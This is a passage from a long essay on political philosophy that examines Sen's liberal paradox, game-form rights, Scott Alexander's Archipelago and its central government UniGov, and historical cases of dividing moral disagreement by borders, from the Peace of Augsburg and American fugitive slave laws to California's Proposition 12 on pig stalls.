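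Nozick thought that Sen had misdescribed rights. If Nozick has a right to choose between living in New York and living in Massachusetts, and he chooses Massachusetts, society should not then rank outcomes in which he lives in New York, because his choice has already settled where he lives. Society can rank only the outcomes that remain possible after people have exercised their rights.

Later theorists developed this view with game forms. Hammond (1996), in *Game Forms versus Social Choice Rules as Models of Rights*, associates this shift especially with Robert Sugden and Peter Gärdenfors. A game form lists the people involved, the actions each may take and the outcome of every combination of actions, but not what anybody wants. A person with a right may take any action on their list, and others may not stop them or take actions that aren't on their own lists, such as forcing Nozick to New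 York at gunpoint.

The change removes a contradiction that Gibbard had found among rights themselves. Suppose Hill wants its boats to match Shore's, while Shore wants the colours to differ. Shore would rather repaint its boats whenever the colours match, and Hill would rather repaint its own whenever they differ. If a right to choose your boats' colour means that society must always follow your preference about it, every combination of colours violates one community's right, even without the Pareto principle. With a game form, each community chooses its own boats' colour, so one of them is disappointed but neither's right is violated.

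Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) also argue that Sen's definition often conflicts with our intuitive idea of a right. In Suzumura's example, Prude and Lewd each own a copy of the book, and Prude wants to read his only if Lewd is reading too. He does not know what Lewd will do, so he plays safe and leaves his copy shut. Lewd reads. Prude would now prefer to have read his copy, and the two outcomes differ only in whether he reads, so by Sen's definition society has violated his liberty. But nobody stopped him from reading, and he left his copy shut only because he guessed wrong about Lewd.

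Rights defined as game forms can still conflict with the Pareto principle. Suppose again that each man owns a copy, but this time each has a firm preference about whether he reads it himself and a stronger one about whether the other man does. The table shows how they rank the four outcomes.

| | Lewd reads | Lewd does not read |
|---|---|---|
| **Prude reads** | Prude's 4th choice, Lewd's 1st | 2nd choice for both |
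| **Prude does not read** | 3rd choice for both | Prude's 1st choice, Lewd's 4th |

Prude is better off not reading, and Lewd is better off reading, whatever the other does. So Lewd reads and Prude doesn't, and each gets his third choice when both could have had their second. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person has a choice that is better for him whatever the other does, but both would do better if both chose differently.

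Agreeing on the rights themselves does not help either. In another of Suzumura's examples, two men choose between a system that lets each pick his own religion and one in which society picks a single religion for both. Under either system, each decides for himself whether to read a certain book. One man wants religious freedom on principle and the other prefers its results, so they agree on the freer system. The second man then reads the book and the first doesn't, though both would have preferred it the other way round. Communities could likewise agree unanimously to divide an island, yet all dislike something the division produces.

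### Enforcing promises about private life

Prude and Lewd could sign a contract under which Prude reads and Lewd does not. But each would gain by breaking it, whether or not the other kept it, so somebody would have to enforce it.

Sen worried that this would mean policing private life. An officer would have to check that Prude was really reading and not just turning the pages, and that Lewd had no second copy under his mattress. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) describes how enforcement would escalate. If Lewd picks up the book a week later, the state orders him to pay Prude a penalty, imprisons him if he refuses, and uses force if he resists. The post points out that the law does not enforce every contract people might freely make, so lawmakers have to judge which ones deserve enforcement.

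If the contract isn't enforced, Prude and Lewd lose an outcome they both wanted, but each remains free to change his mind about what he reads. That freedom seems more important than the deal when the deal concerns a novel, and perhaps less important when it concerns the pigs.

Suppose Hill takes its girls out of school at twelve, and Shore's people mind this as much as Hill's people mind Shore's stalls. Each community wants to keep its own practice but would give it up to end the other's. Without a contract, they face the same dilemma as the two readers, and both practices continue. A contract could end both, but inspectors would have to visit Shore's barns and Hill's classrooms. This intrusion is tolerable because they can count stalls and pupils without searching anyone's bedroom. If Shore instead agreed that nobody there would dance at home on the sacred day, inspectors would have to look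 into every kitchen.

Neighbours who expect to deal with each other for a long time may not need anyone to enforce their agreements. Shore, for example, may keep its stalls open because it knows that Hill would otherwise close its classrooms again. But each must be able to see what the other is doing, which is far harder for domains in different star systems.

A contract between communities also binds people who never agreed to it. Prude signs away only his own evenings, but when Shore's council signs a contract, it binds the farmers who voted against it. Those farmers can use their exit right and move their pigs elsewhere, unless Hill has bought the same promise from every other community that would accept them.

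## Scott Alexander's Archipelago and its central government

Hill could close off every refuge only because the farmers had so few communities to choose from. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) imagines a world where this would be nearly impossible, because any group that dislikes the existing communities can sail away and found its own. This world has a central government called UniGov, whose duties Alexander describes more concretely than Nozick described those of his central authority.

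Two versions of the essay carry the same date. In what seems to be the earlier one, Alexander credits Nozick's "meta-utopia" and Patchwork, a plan by the blogger Mencius Moldbug, with the same idea. He says he came up with it himself, as a role-playing game, before he knew of either. The version on Slate Star Codex Abridged, a site that reprints his posts, mentions only Nozick.

The game began with players who wanted to run very different countries in one shared world but could not explain why the people with mile-long starships had not invaded the people who still jousted on horseback. Alexander solved this with a world government with superhuman powers, which held each homeland at the level of technology and magic its people had chosen and kept everyone else out. The essay keeps the idea that very unequal communities can live side by side if something stronger than all of them protects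 the weak.

### Harms that come from the surrounding culture

Alexander starts from the liberal rule that people may do as they like unless they harm someone else. He thinks this rule works badly for harms that come from the surrounding culture. A cigarette billboard does not force anyone to smoke, but if more people smoke where there are billboards, saying that each of them chose to is a weak defense. When Alexander was on a diet, his colleagues kept leaving open boxes of doughnuts in the doctors' lounge, and he could not resist them. He doesn't accuse his colleagues of doing anything wrong, but he could not get the workplace he wanted through his own choices alone.

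A government could respond by treating indirect harms the same way it treats violence and theft. Alexander calls this the Loose Principle of Harm, and he fears it would bring back the fights that liberalism was supposed to end. Opponents of gay marriage could say it spreads disease, and opponents of religious schools could say the pupils will grow up to commit hate crimes. Each side could dispute the other's evidence for years, and meanwhile the stronger side would ban what it disliked. He argues that religious freedom works better because Catholics and Protestants can live together without first settling who is right.

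Alexander's solution is to let groups choose what individuals cannot choose alone. He imagines a wizard who reveals an unknown archipelago and gives a free ship to any group large enough to start a self-sustaining colony. Conservatives start a colony that has only wholesome films, and dieters start one where nobody may leave doughnuts in the doctors' lounge. Most islands have a charter and invite only people who agree with it. Their governments can range from absolute monarchy to direct democracy. The liberal rule of living as you like and leaving others alone now applies to whole islands.

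This works well for the founders, who all want the same surroundings. It works less well for their children, who never signed the charter, and for founders who change their minds. If the dieters disagree about whether to ban butter as well, they will again be arguing about indirect harm, though on a smaller scale and with the option to leave.

### What UniGov does

| What UniGov does | Why | Where it acts |
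|---|---|---|
| Keeps an army, which the communities pay for, to stop invasions | Alexander treats peace as an obvious gain | At the border |
| Makes communities stop pollution that harms others, by force if they refuse | One island's carbon emissions could ruin another | The harm crosses the border, but the factories are inside |
| Stops outsiders from sending media or technology into a community that does not want them | Unwanted ideas could wear away its way of life | At the border |
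| Runs embassies, gives anyone who wants to leave a free ticket, and punishes people who hold them back | A child may grow up to reject the community's values | Mostly inside |
| Enforces strict laws on child-rearing | Abused children may be too young to escape, or may think that leaving is a betrayal | Inside |
| Teaches every child about the other communities | Children cannot ask to go somewhere they have never heard of | Inside |
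| Governs a capital that admits everyone, and gives ships to new groups | Some leavers will want no existing island, or find none that will take them | Outside the other communities |
| Charges extra tax to people who use one community's services and then move away to avoid paying for them | Parents could enjoy good schools on a high-tax island and then go back to a cheaper one | Inside the new home |
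| Collects general taxes | UniGov needs money, and Alexander imagines that most people pay gladly | Inside |

Alexander calls UniGov a night-watchman state except for its work with children and its evening out of taxes, which are large exceptions. Only the army and the ban on unwanted media can operate mostly at the border. UniGov's other tasks require action inside the communities, including the rule against pollution, which requires somebody to inspect chimneys.

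Alexander also gives the central government more powers as the essay goes on. When he considers whether his scheme would permit racial segregation, he adds taxes that move money from richer communities to poorer ones, reparations, and a strong central government to stop communities from hurting each other. He points out that in the segregated American South, a white-controlled government divided the resources, and white people took what they wanted from black communities. Separation would not have protected those communities unless someone had also addressed the inequality they started with.

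The tax on people who move is harder to defend. Alexander first suggests that they pay it to the community they left. But a lesbian who had fled a hostile island might then have to support it for years, so he considers having her pay UniGov instead. She would no longer be funding the island, but she would still owe the tax, so leaving could cost her money even though the ticket out is free. UniGov would have to find out whether a family left to avoid taxes or because it could no longer bear the place, and many families would truthfully give both reasons.

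The ban on unwanted media raises a different worry, because each community decides how much contact all its members have with the outside. An adult can read foreign novels only if her community permits it or she leaves. Alexander makes an exception for children.

### A daughter who may want to leave

In Alexander's example, a couple on a conservative Christian island called Christiantopia have a daughter who turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. We'll call her Ruth and assume the island keeps out all foreign books and films, as UniGov's rules allow.

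UniGov first has to know that Ruth exists. Parents who dread the compulsory class could hide a birth, so UniGov needs a register of children and someone to check it. When Ruth is old enough, a UniGov teacher tells her about the other communities, starting with the capital, and explains where to find the nearest representative. UniGov can test whether she remembers how to get there, but if everyone she loves says the teacher is lying, it would have trouble finding out whether she believes the teacher.

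The class must also give Ruth what Alexander calls a "basic non-brainwashed view of the world". Her parents think that people who leave risk going to hell. If the teacher says that life on other islands is good, the parents will think she has left out the most important fact, but if she mentions hell, she may frighten Ruth out of ever asking to go. Alexander wanted a neutral principle that does not let one philosophy judge the others, but it is hard to see how any such lesson could be neutral in that sense. UniGov has to decide that children should be able to leave the faith, whatever the faith teaches about leaving.

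Suppose Ruth walks into the embassy at thirteen. Alexander sets no minimum age and wants her to have a ticket as soon as she decides, so a seven-year-old angry about her bedtime would also get one. UniGov could instead give young children a trial stay in the capital. But the communities control who may enter, so UniGov would also have to require Christiantopia to readmit Ruth if she changed her mind.

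UniGov must also find out whether anyone has tried to stop Ruth. Alexander writes that if a community uses the slightest coercion, UniGov "burns their city and salts their field". He is surely exaggerating, but any severe punishment of the whole city would hurt other children, and Ruth might protect them by keeping quiet about her father's threats. Jailing her father would serve her better. No penalty would help if, like Kartini, she stayed out of love for her parents.

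Then someone has to take Ruth in. Alexander has UniGov fly her to an island of lesbian separatists, and if they refused her, the capital would have to accept her. Nozick and Kukathas made no such provision for people whom no community wants. A thirteen-year-old will also need a guardian, a school and some money, which Alexander does not mention. Okin's mother of three would need even more help.

UniGov might judge its success by counting how many children leave their communities. In a later post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that if 99 per cent of the children in his own community stayed, he would suspect brainwashing. A reader there argued that the Amish and Hasidic Jews keep their members by making it very hard to leave. But people also stay because they are content, so UniGov could learn more by comparing groups of children. If gay children in Christiantopia left no more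 often than other children there, that would be a strong sign that something was stopping them from leaving.

### Someone who cannot bear what another island does

If Hill and Shore were part of the Archipelago, the woman in Hill would still want no pig anywhere to live in a narrow stall. Shore has not invaded Hill, polluted its stream or broadcast anything to it. UniGov would let Hill keep out all news of the stalls and would give her a free ticket to another island, but neither measure would help the pigs.

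Alexander's argument for separate islands begins with harms that depend on exposure. Doughnuts tempt people who see them, for example, so a dieter is better off on an island without any. The argument does not cover the woman's case, because distance does not weaken her objection.

Alexander does discuss people who object to what others do elsewhere. A conservative Christian law school in Canada wanted to ban its students from having sex before marriage, and the province was trying to deny it accreditation. He thought the critics should study at one of the dozens of other law schools, and he accepted that by the same reasoning white separatists may live apart. This is a good reply to someone who finds the students distasteful. But Alexander lets people do their own thing only if they harm no one else, and the woman in Hill thinks that Shore is harming the pigs.

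UniGov's treatment of children also makes it hard for Alexander to dismiss her. UniGov protects children because they did not choose their community and cannot leave it without help, and both are true of pigs. Alexander could reply that only beings who might one day choose a community deserve this protection, but that would also exclude people with very severe mental disabilities, and he would hardly want UniGov to abandon them. People on other islands who care how Christiantopia treats Ruth have a crossing preference, and UniGov enforces it as law. So crossing preferences count in the Archipelago if they are on UniGov's list.

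Alexander does not describe how anyone could add to the list. If the islands vote on it, Hill will campaign for an animal welfare law and Christiantopia for a law against blasphemy, and the islands will resume the old fights over whose values to impose, this time through the central government. A fixed list would run into Yudkowsky's objection to rules that nobody can amend. Alexander hopes that the islands will regard each other as political parties in the same country do, as opponents who are proud of what they share. That is plausible when they disagree about films, but less so when one side thinks the other is torturing animals.

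Meaningness, an unfinished online book about how people find meaning, says the main ideological obstacle to an archipelago is universalism, the belief that meanings must be the same for everyone everywhere. It associates this belief especially with the baby boomers and expected politics to become more tolerant of separate ways of life as Generation X took over. But a person can be happy for others to worship and marry as they please and still think that nobody anywhere should torture a child. Most people are universalists about something, and it would be odd to hope they give up all such beliefs.

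### No spare islands

Alexander himself raises the most obvious criticism, that the real world has no vast supply of empty land. He adds that people seldom leave even when they can. Americans can move to Canada or choose among fifty states with different taxes and schools, but few move for political reasons, because they have homes, jobs, friends and family where they are. If hardly anyone will leave, the right to leave does little to restrain oppressive communities.

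He returned to the problem in 2025, in Astral Codex Ten's *Should Strong Gods Bet On GDP*. He guessed that probably fewer than a tenth of Americans, even on a generous count, belong to a close community with its own strong values. His best explanation was that building towns is expensive and most people have to live near their work, so if advanced AI made everyone rich enough to do without a job, many more might join one. Readers objected that Americans are already rich and that most people want the benefits of close community without its demands. Alexander answered that founding a community is more like founding a company than like joining a gym, so many people who could never start a good one might still join one. Neither side had much more than anecdotes. The Amish, whom he describes as very poor, show that money is not always necessary.

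Even if Alexander is right about money, it cannot replace the unlimited land that his islands provide. When land is unlimited, a new community takes nothing from anyone, so he never needs a rule for how much each community gets. In a finite world, UniGov could give every unhappy group the fresh start it promises only by taking land from existing communities, and someone would have to decide which ones lose it.

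Alexander more modestly suggests that people form subcultures, especially online, where a forum's moderators may already affect what its members see more than censorship laws do. Such subcultures answer the doughnut problem fairly well. But a forum cannot write its own criminal law, and its members still share a government with everyone else.

### Pressure towards sameness

Alexander thinks free exit will make communities less oppressive. If workers can move to a communally owned factory nearby, the old factory's owners will probably have to let them unionise. But a monastery whose monks rise at three in the morning may also have to relax its rule or lose novices if a neighbouring island offers the same prayers and a later start. Competition for members puts pressure on demanding communities as well as cruel ones, so the islands could grow alike over many generations. Alexander noticed that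 American states have not converged in this way, but also that few people choose between them on political grounds. When people rarely leave, free exit does little to reduce oppression either.

Ideas could erase the differences between communities even if nobody moved. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (Ramsahoye, 2026) considers how divisions like Nozick's might develop after advanced AI and describes two opposite dangers. Open borders could allow one expanding culture, or just a very catchy set of ideas, to take over all the others, while closed borders could allow each community to lock its members in, perhaps by using AI to screen every message from outside. In the extreme case, a community could design its members so that they never want to leave, and the right to exit would then not protect them.

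UniGov's rule on media helps protect communities from being taken over by another's culture, but it also makes it easier for a community to lock in its own values. UniGov's class for children gives every community the same limited exposure to outside ideas. The class may also make the islands more alike, since it teaches all children the same account of the world and lists the capital first among the places they could go.

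One reply is that no particular community has to last. Alexander told readers on Astral Codex Ten that he would be happy with strong communities that each survive a generation or two, as long as new ones keep replacing them. That may be enough to maintain variety, but it will disappoint people who mainly want their own way of life to continue. Nozick expected these people to be the framework's most natural supporters.

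### A government that can crush the islands

A government strong enough to free Ruth could also use its power against the communities it governs. A pseudonymous comment on the discussion site Hacker News, copied by Frontpage, compares an archipelago to Mao's Hundred Flowers campaign, which encouraged people to speak up and led to a purge. The commenter argues that splitting society into many small communities makes it easier for the state around them to destroy any that get in its way, and that Alexander avoided this problem by imagining that no such state existed. The commenter gives no evidence beyond the analogy, but the reasoning is sound and also applies to UniGov, because a single island would have little hope against an army funded by all the others.

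Unifixion's 2026 essay *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* replies that a central body should have the narrowest possible task. Its model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which tries to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The essay argues that if activists used the agency to promote gay rights in Iran, it would lose credibility there and Iran might get nuclear weapons. On this view, UniGov is safe in the same way because its only task is to protect the right to leave.

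Alexander gives UniGov much more to do than that. Protecting the right to leave is itself a broad task, because securing Ruth's requires teachers, embassies, police, a register of children, and laws on how parents may behave. Unifixion also complains that the American federal government outgrew its constitutional limits during the Great Depression. If that is right, writing down a narrow mandate does not keep it narrow, especially when the body that holds it also has the army.

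It might be safer to give UniGov an army that could defeat any one island but not most of them together. That army could still stop Shore from raiding Hill, and the islands could resist if UniGov turned on them. But if most of the islands wanted to keep their daughters at home, UniGov could not force them to let anyone leave.

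## Three real divisions: Augsburg, American slavery and California's pork law

No real government has had UniGov's army or its supply of empty islands, but people have often used borders to live with deep moral disagreement. In 1555 the Holy Roman Empire let each ruler choose between two religions and gave dissenters a right to leave. The United States allowed slavery in some states and not in others, and made the free states return people who escaped. In 2018 California's voters banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small stalls, although nearly all the pigs were in other states. These cases were chosen because they differ, so they cannot show how often divisions succeed, but they do show how particular rules worked once people had strong reasons to get around them.

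### One religion for each territory

The Holy Roman Empire was a loose union of several hundred territories in and around present-day Germany, under an elected emperor. Princes ruled many of them, bishops and abbots ruled others, and some were self-governing cities. After the Reformation, Catholics and Lutherans fought two wars, in 1546–47 and 1552, and neither side managed to reunite everyone in one church. At Augsburg in 1555 they agreed on a peace that was supposed to last until Christians reunited.

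*The Religious Peace of Augsburg (September 25, 1555)*, in GHDI's collection of German historical documents, gives the terms. Catholic and Lutheran rulers promised not to attack each other over religion or force each other to change it, and each could decide the religion of his own land. The famous Latin summary, *cuius regio, eius religio* (roughly, "whoever rules chooses the religion"), came later. The encyclopedia article *Augsburg, Religious Peace of (1555)* traces it to a law professor, Joachim Stephan, in 1586.

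Only the rulers and the self-governing cities had this freedom. According to RETOPEA's *Augsburg 1555*, everyone else had to follow their ruler's faith or emigrate. In most territories, the value community was therefore just the ruler, and his subjects were assigned to him along with the land.

The right to emigrate allowed a Lutheran in a Catholic land to sell his property, take his wife and children and settle elsewhere, once he had paid any back taxes and, if he was a serf, a reasonable sum for his release. The negotiators at Augsburg at least answered the questions about property and family that Nozick left open. But the clause mentions wives and children only as people a man takes with him when he leaves.

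The right to leave was weaker in practice than it looks. Custom determined what counted as a reasonable sum for a serf's release, and his lord had every reason to claim that the customary sum was high. A buyer who knew that a farmer had to leave could offer him very little for his fields, and no other ruler had to let the farmer in. Rulers could also tell dissenters to conform or go, so the clause that allowed some families to escape could help a ruler get rid of others.

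Outsiders could do little for dissenters who stayed. The peace forbade a ruler to entice another ruler's subjects to change religion, or to take them under his protection if they did. A Lutheran prince could welcome refugees from the Catholic territory next door, but he could not protect the Lutherans who remained there. Kukathas would ask outsiders for much the same restraint, though he would let them argue.

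The peace also covered only Catholics and Lutherans. It left out the Anabaptists, who baptised adults, often refused to swear oaths or fight, and had hardly any rulers on their side. It left out Calvinists too, which mattered more as some powerful princes adopted Calvinism. The first was the Elector Palatine in the 1560s, who insisted that his beliefs fitted the Lutheran confession. The Lutheran princes did not want a war over it, so he stayed in the settlement. But Calvinists had no secure place in it until 1648, because its founders had fixed a list of acceptable religions and people's beliefs kept changing.

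### When a bishop converted

A prince inherited his land, but a Catholic archbishop held his through his Church office. If an archbishop became a Lutheran, could he keep the territory and convert its people?

The two sides could not agree, and the text of the peace records this. Ferdinand, who was negotiating for his brother, Emperor Charles V, imposed a rule on his own authority. A bishop who left the Catholic Church had to give up his office and its lands at once, and a Catholic would succeed him. Lutherans had grounds to call this one-sided, since a Lutheran prince who turned Catholic could make his whole territory Catholic. Catholics could reply that the land had never belonged to the bishop personally. Ferdinand also promised that Lutheran nobles and townspeople already living under bishops could keep their faith, but he put this in a separate declaration, and Catholic rulers later denied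 that it bound them.

The rule was tested in 1582, when the archbishop of Cologne, Gebhard Truchsess von Waldburg, became a Protestant and tried to keep his territory. He was one of the seven electors who chose the emperor, and three of the others were Protestants, so his conversion would have given Protestants a majority. Catholics chose a Bavarian prince to replace him and won the Cologne War of 1583–88 with Bavarian and Spanish troops. The encyclopedia article *Peace of Augsburg* presents this as the situation that Ferdinand had foreseen.

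As long as all the domains share an institution that makes decisions for everyone, people in each one have a practical interest in what the others believe, because those beliefs affect the votes. This gave people a reason to care about Cologne even if they had no preferences that crossed the borders.

### The banners of Donauwörth

In cities where Catholics and Lutherans already lived side by side, the peace required each group to leave the other's ceremonies alone. Donauwörth, a small city on the Danube, had a Lutheran council and a Catholic minority centred on a monastery. The council tolerated Catholic processions if the marchers kept their banners furled inside the town. In 1606 the monks marched with their banners flying, and a Lutheran crowd attacked them.

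Both sides could appeal to the peace. It protected the ceremony the Catholics were performing, but the council thought the monks had broken a local arrangement that prevented unrest. Emperor Rudolf II, a Catholic, took the Catholics' side through a court whose members he appointed. After more unrest in 1607, he outlawed the city. By custom the Lutheran Duke of Württemberg, a leading ruler in the city's region, should have carried out the sentence, but Rudolf gave the job to the Catholic Duke Maximilian of Bavaria. Maximilian occupied Donauwörth that December, kept it as security for his expenses and made it Catholic.

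The quarrel about banners could have stayed local if Protestants had trusted the emperor to judge it fairly, but many now thought he would use any small violation as an excuse to take a city from them. In 1608 a group of Protestant rulers walked out of the Empire's assembly and formed a military alliance, and Catholic rulers formed their own the next year. The Empire therefore already had two opposing military alliances when Protestants in Bohemia revolted in 1618.

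The Thirty Years' War had causes beyond the rules of 1555. *Peace of Augsburg* traces the war to the failure to secure a broader peace, but the Bohemian rebels were also defending the political rights of their nobles, and Denmark, Sweden and France joined for reasons of their own. The settlement had also prevented a general religious war in the Empire for 63 years. Donauwörth supports the narrower conclusion that a border authority belonging to one value community can turn a minor dispute into a threat to all the others. Alexander never explains whose values the commanders of UniGov's army would hold.

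### What changed in 1648

The Peace of Westphalia, which ended the war, restored the Augsburg settlement and admitted Calvinists to it. It also took away much of a ruler's power over his subjects' religion. A church that held property or worshipped publicly in a place on 1 January 1624 could generally go on doing so, whatever faith the ruler later adopted. When the Elector of Saxony converted to Catholicism in 1697 to become king of Poland, Saxony stayed Lutheran.

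This worked better than arguing over who had the true faith, probably because people can check a date without agreeing on theology. But each side wanted a date that favored it. Protestants wanted 1618, before the Catholic victories in the war, and Catholics wanted a year around 1630, after them. Anyone a ruler had driven out before 1624 gained nothing from the rule, and the emperor won an exemption for most of his family's lands.

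The treaties gave some protection even to minorities who had not worshipped openly in 1624. They could pray at home, attend church across the border and send their children to schools abroad. A ruler could still order them to leave, but he had to give them at least three years to do so. In the meantime they could keep their property, have somebody manage it and come back to look after it. The farmer therefore no longer had to sell in a hurry to a buyer who knew he had no choice.

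Rulers did not always obey the treaties. In 1731 the Archbishop of Salzburg ordered about 20,000 Protestants out of his territory and gave those without land only eight days to leave. The treaties limited how a ruler could expel people but did not oblige anybody to take them in. Most of the Salzburg Protestants found a home because the King of Prussia wanted settlers for farmland that plague had emptied. If he had already had enough farmers, the right to leave Salzburg would have been much less useful to them.

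Catholics and Protestants also now met separately in the Empire's assembly on religious questions, and a decision needed the agreement of both groups. According to GHDI, this settlement remained the basic law of religious coexistence in the Empire until 1803. Exhaustion after thirty years of war surely helped it last. Still, this longer-lasting settlement gave rulers less control over their own domains than the 1555 version did, and gave minorities more protection without making them move.

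### A duty to return people who escaped

The American Constitution left each state to decide whether to allow slavery. Northern states abolished it, many of them gradually, while southern states kept it. Enslaved people were the most affected by this division but had no say in it. They could not vote or legally leave the person who claimed to own them, so the arrangement fails the most basic condition of any scheme that relies on consent. The division is relevant here mainly for its rule about the border.

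Under Article IV of the US Constitution, people who escaped from slavery into a free state did not become free, and the state had to hand them over to whoever had a legal claim to their labour. The Peace of Augsburg let a German lord demand payment for a serf who left, whereas a slaveholder could demand the person's return. Pennsylvania could therefore ban slavery among its own residents but could not offer refuge to people who had escaped from slavery in other states.

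Margaret Morgan's case shows how far this went. She grew up in Maryland, where her parents' owner let them live as though free but never formally freed them. She married a free Black man and moved to Pennsylvania, where she had at least one more child. In 1837 the owner's heir sent a slave-catcher, Edward Prigg, to bring her back. A local magistrate refused to help, but Prigg took her and her children to Maryland. Pennsylvania convicted him of kidnapping.

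In *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. Justice Joseph Story wrote that a slaveholder could recapture an escaped slave in any state and that Pennsylvania could not interfere. But he also wrote that returning fugitives was the federal government's responsibility, so states did not have to make their officials help. Massachusetts and Pennsylvania soon forbade their officials to help and closed their jails to slave-catchers. These measures became known as personal liberty laws.

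Congress replied with the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, which gave the work to federal commissioners and marshals and put heavy pressure on everybody else:

- A commissioner earned ten dollars if he sent the accused person south and five if he did not. Milestone Documents' *Fugitive Slave Act of 1850* treats this as a conflict of interest. Defenders said that sending someone back took more paperwork.
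- The accused had no right to a jury, even in the state they had supposedly escaped from, as the historian David Potter notes in a passage that the history blog Last Best Hope of Earth's *The Fugitive Slave* (2016) quotes. They could not testify for themselves either.
- A marshal who refused to carry out a warrant faced a fine of $1,000. According to the text in Ohio State University's *Fugitive Slave Act*, he was also liable for a prisoner's full value if the prisoner got away, even if he had not allowed it.
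- Anyone who hid or rescued a fugitive risked a fine of up to $1,000 and six months in prison. The extracts in *The Fugitives from Justice Act, 1850* add damages of $1,000 for each person lost.
- Marshals could order bystanders to join in a capture.

Very few slaves escaped to the North. The encyclopedia article *Fugitive Slave Act of 1850* puts successful escapes at several hundred a year by 1843, when the country had around two and a half million slaves. Yet it also describes slavery in the border states as unstable because of these escapes. A slaveholder near Pennsylvania had to consider that anyone he mistreated might escape. Slaveholders seem to have understood well that credible threats to leave matter, as Okin argues.

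### Taking part in what one condemns

Before 1850, a Bostonian who hated slavery could keep away from it. Under the Fugitive Slave Act of that year, a marshal could order him to help catch a neighbour who had escaped slavery. In 1854 soldiers marched Anthony Burns, who had escaped from Virginia, through Boston to a ship that took him back, while thousands of people watched.

No border can satisfy someone who wants slavery to end everywhere, because that preference crosses borders. But a division could satisfy someone who only refuses to help slaveholders, by letting each domain decide what its own people will do. The Constitution instead made free states enforce the property rules of slave states, so northerners who might have tolerated slavery at a distance had to support it at home.

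But letting the free states refuse to return fugitives would not have been neutral either. If Pennsylvania returned them, it helped keep people enslaved, and if it sheltered them, it made slavery harder to maintain in Maryland. Any rule about escapees had to favour one domain's values over the other's. Schemes that give everyone an exit right do so openly, and a slave state could never have accepted them.

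More northern states passed personal liberty laws after 1850, some of which promised accused fugitives a lawyer and a jury. In 1854 a crowd in Milwaukee broke into a jail and freed Joshua Glover, who had escaped from slavery in Missouri and later reached Canada. Federal officers arrested Sherman Booth, a newspaper editor who had helped to gather the crowd. Wisconsin's highest court went further than the personal liberty laws by declaring the Fugitive Slave Act unconstitutional and releasing Booth. In *Ableman v. Booth* (1859), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed this, ruling that a state court could not free a federal prisoner and that the Act was valid. On this question the slave states wanted a powerful central government to overrule free states that insisted on their right to govern themselves.

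The two sides also fought over land that neither yet controlled. In 1820 Congress drew a line across much of the western territory and allowed slavery only south of it, except in Missouri. In 1854 it let the settlers of Kansas and Nebraska decide whether to allow slavery, and armed supporters of each side went to Kansas and killed each other. Every new state sent two senators to Washington, so, as at Cologne, a local choice affected everyone.

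South Carolina was the first state to leave the Union, in December 1860. In their official explanation, its leaders complained at length about personal liberty laws, which northern states used to obstruct the return of escaped slaves. They also complained that northerners condemned slavery as sinful and tolerated societies that agitated against it. They therefore minded what people in other states thought and said, as well as the loss of escaped slaves.

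The division ended with a civil war that killed at least 600,000 soldiers, and in 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery throughout the country. Disputes over fugitives were only part of what drove the states apart, so a better border rule might not have prevented the war. Peace between domains is also a poor measure of a division when some of the people inside them are captives. If northerners had willingly returned everyone who escaped, the division might have lasted longer, but it would have been worse.

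### California's rule for other states' pigs

Many Californians share the objection of the woman in Hill to narrow pig stalls. In November 2018 about 63 per cent of voters there approved Proposition 12. It bans the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in stalls where they could not lie down, stand up, stretch their limbs or turn around, and from those pigs' immediate offspring. Since 2022 each sow must also have at least 24 square feet of floor, a little over two square metres. There are exceptions, such as around the time a sow gives birth. The rule covers cuts such as bacon and chops but not hot dogs or the ham on a pizza.

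California has few pig farms but many people who eat pork. The producers who challenged the law said that Californians ate about 13 per cent of the pork consumed in America and that nearly all of it came from outside the state. According to the Supreme Court transcript, their lawyer argued that very few farmers gave their sows as much space as the law required, and that a farmer in Iowa does not know where his pork will end up.

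No Californian official can order the Iowan to build bigger pens. The law applies to the seller, who breaks it by selling meat that he knows, or should know, came from a pig without enough room. So a supermarket in Los Angeles wants proof from the packing company, the packing company wants it from the farmer, and somebody has to inspect the barn. A farmer who doesn't want the inspection can sell outside California, if his packer keeps the two kinds of pork apart. The producers estimated that meeting the rules would raise farm costs by 9.2 per cent.

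The pork producers argued that California was interfering with trade between states. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate that trade, and courts have long inferred that states may not favour local businesses over outsiders. Proposition 12 applies the same rules to farmers inside and outside California, so the producers needed a broader argument. They proposed that a state should almost never be allowed to enforce a law that controls business in other states. They also argued that a court should strike down the law because its costs to outsiders far exceeded its benefits to Californians.

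### How the Supreme Court treated a moral objection

The producers lost in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The law review article *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* reports that the Court unanimously rejected a separate ban on laws with effects in other states. Such a ban would have threatened many ordinary laws, because almost any rule about what people may sell affects producers elsewhere.

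The argument about costs and benefits divided the justices. Barnett and Blackman (2023), in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, reprint much of the main opinion, in which Justice Neil Gorsuch uses a concession by the producers. They had accepted that a state may ban goods it considers immoral wherever they come from, such as goods made with forced child labor. Gorsuch thought Proposition 12 arguably works the same way. In a part that only two colleagues joined, he added that no court can weigh farmers' money against voters' moral interests, because a judge has no way to determine how much of one is worth how much of the other.

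Most of his colleagues disagreed with him about that. Justia's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which includes the Court's official summary, makes it possible to work out how the votes combined. The producers needed the Court to accept two claims:

| | Courts can weigh these costs and benefits | The producers plausibly described a substantial burden on trade |
|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No |
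| Barrett | No | Yes |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes |
| **In favour** | **6 of 9** | **5 of 9** |

A majority accepted each claim, but only four justices accepted both, so the producers lost five to four. California's victory is less secure than it looks, because Justices Sotomayor and Kagan might vote the other way if producers in another case had better evidence of a burden.

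Chief Justice John Roberts wanted to send the case back to a lower court so that it could weigh the two sides. Howe (2023), in *Court upholds California animal-welfare law*, reports that Justice Brett Kavanaugh accused California of trying to impose its moral preferences on the whole country and warned that other states could copy the method to advance their views on immigration or abortion. For example, a state could refuse goods from firms that employ people without legal status, or from firms that pay for their workers' abortions.

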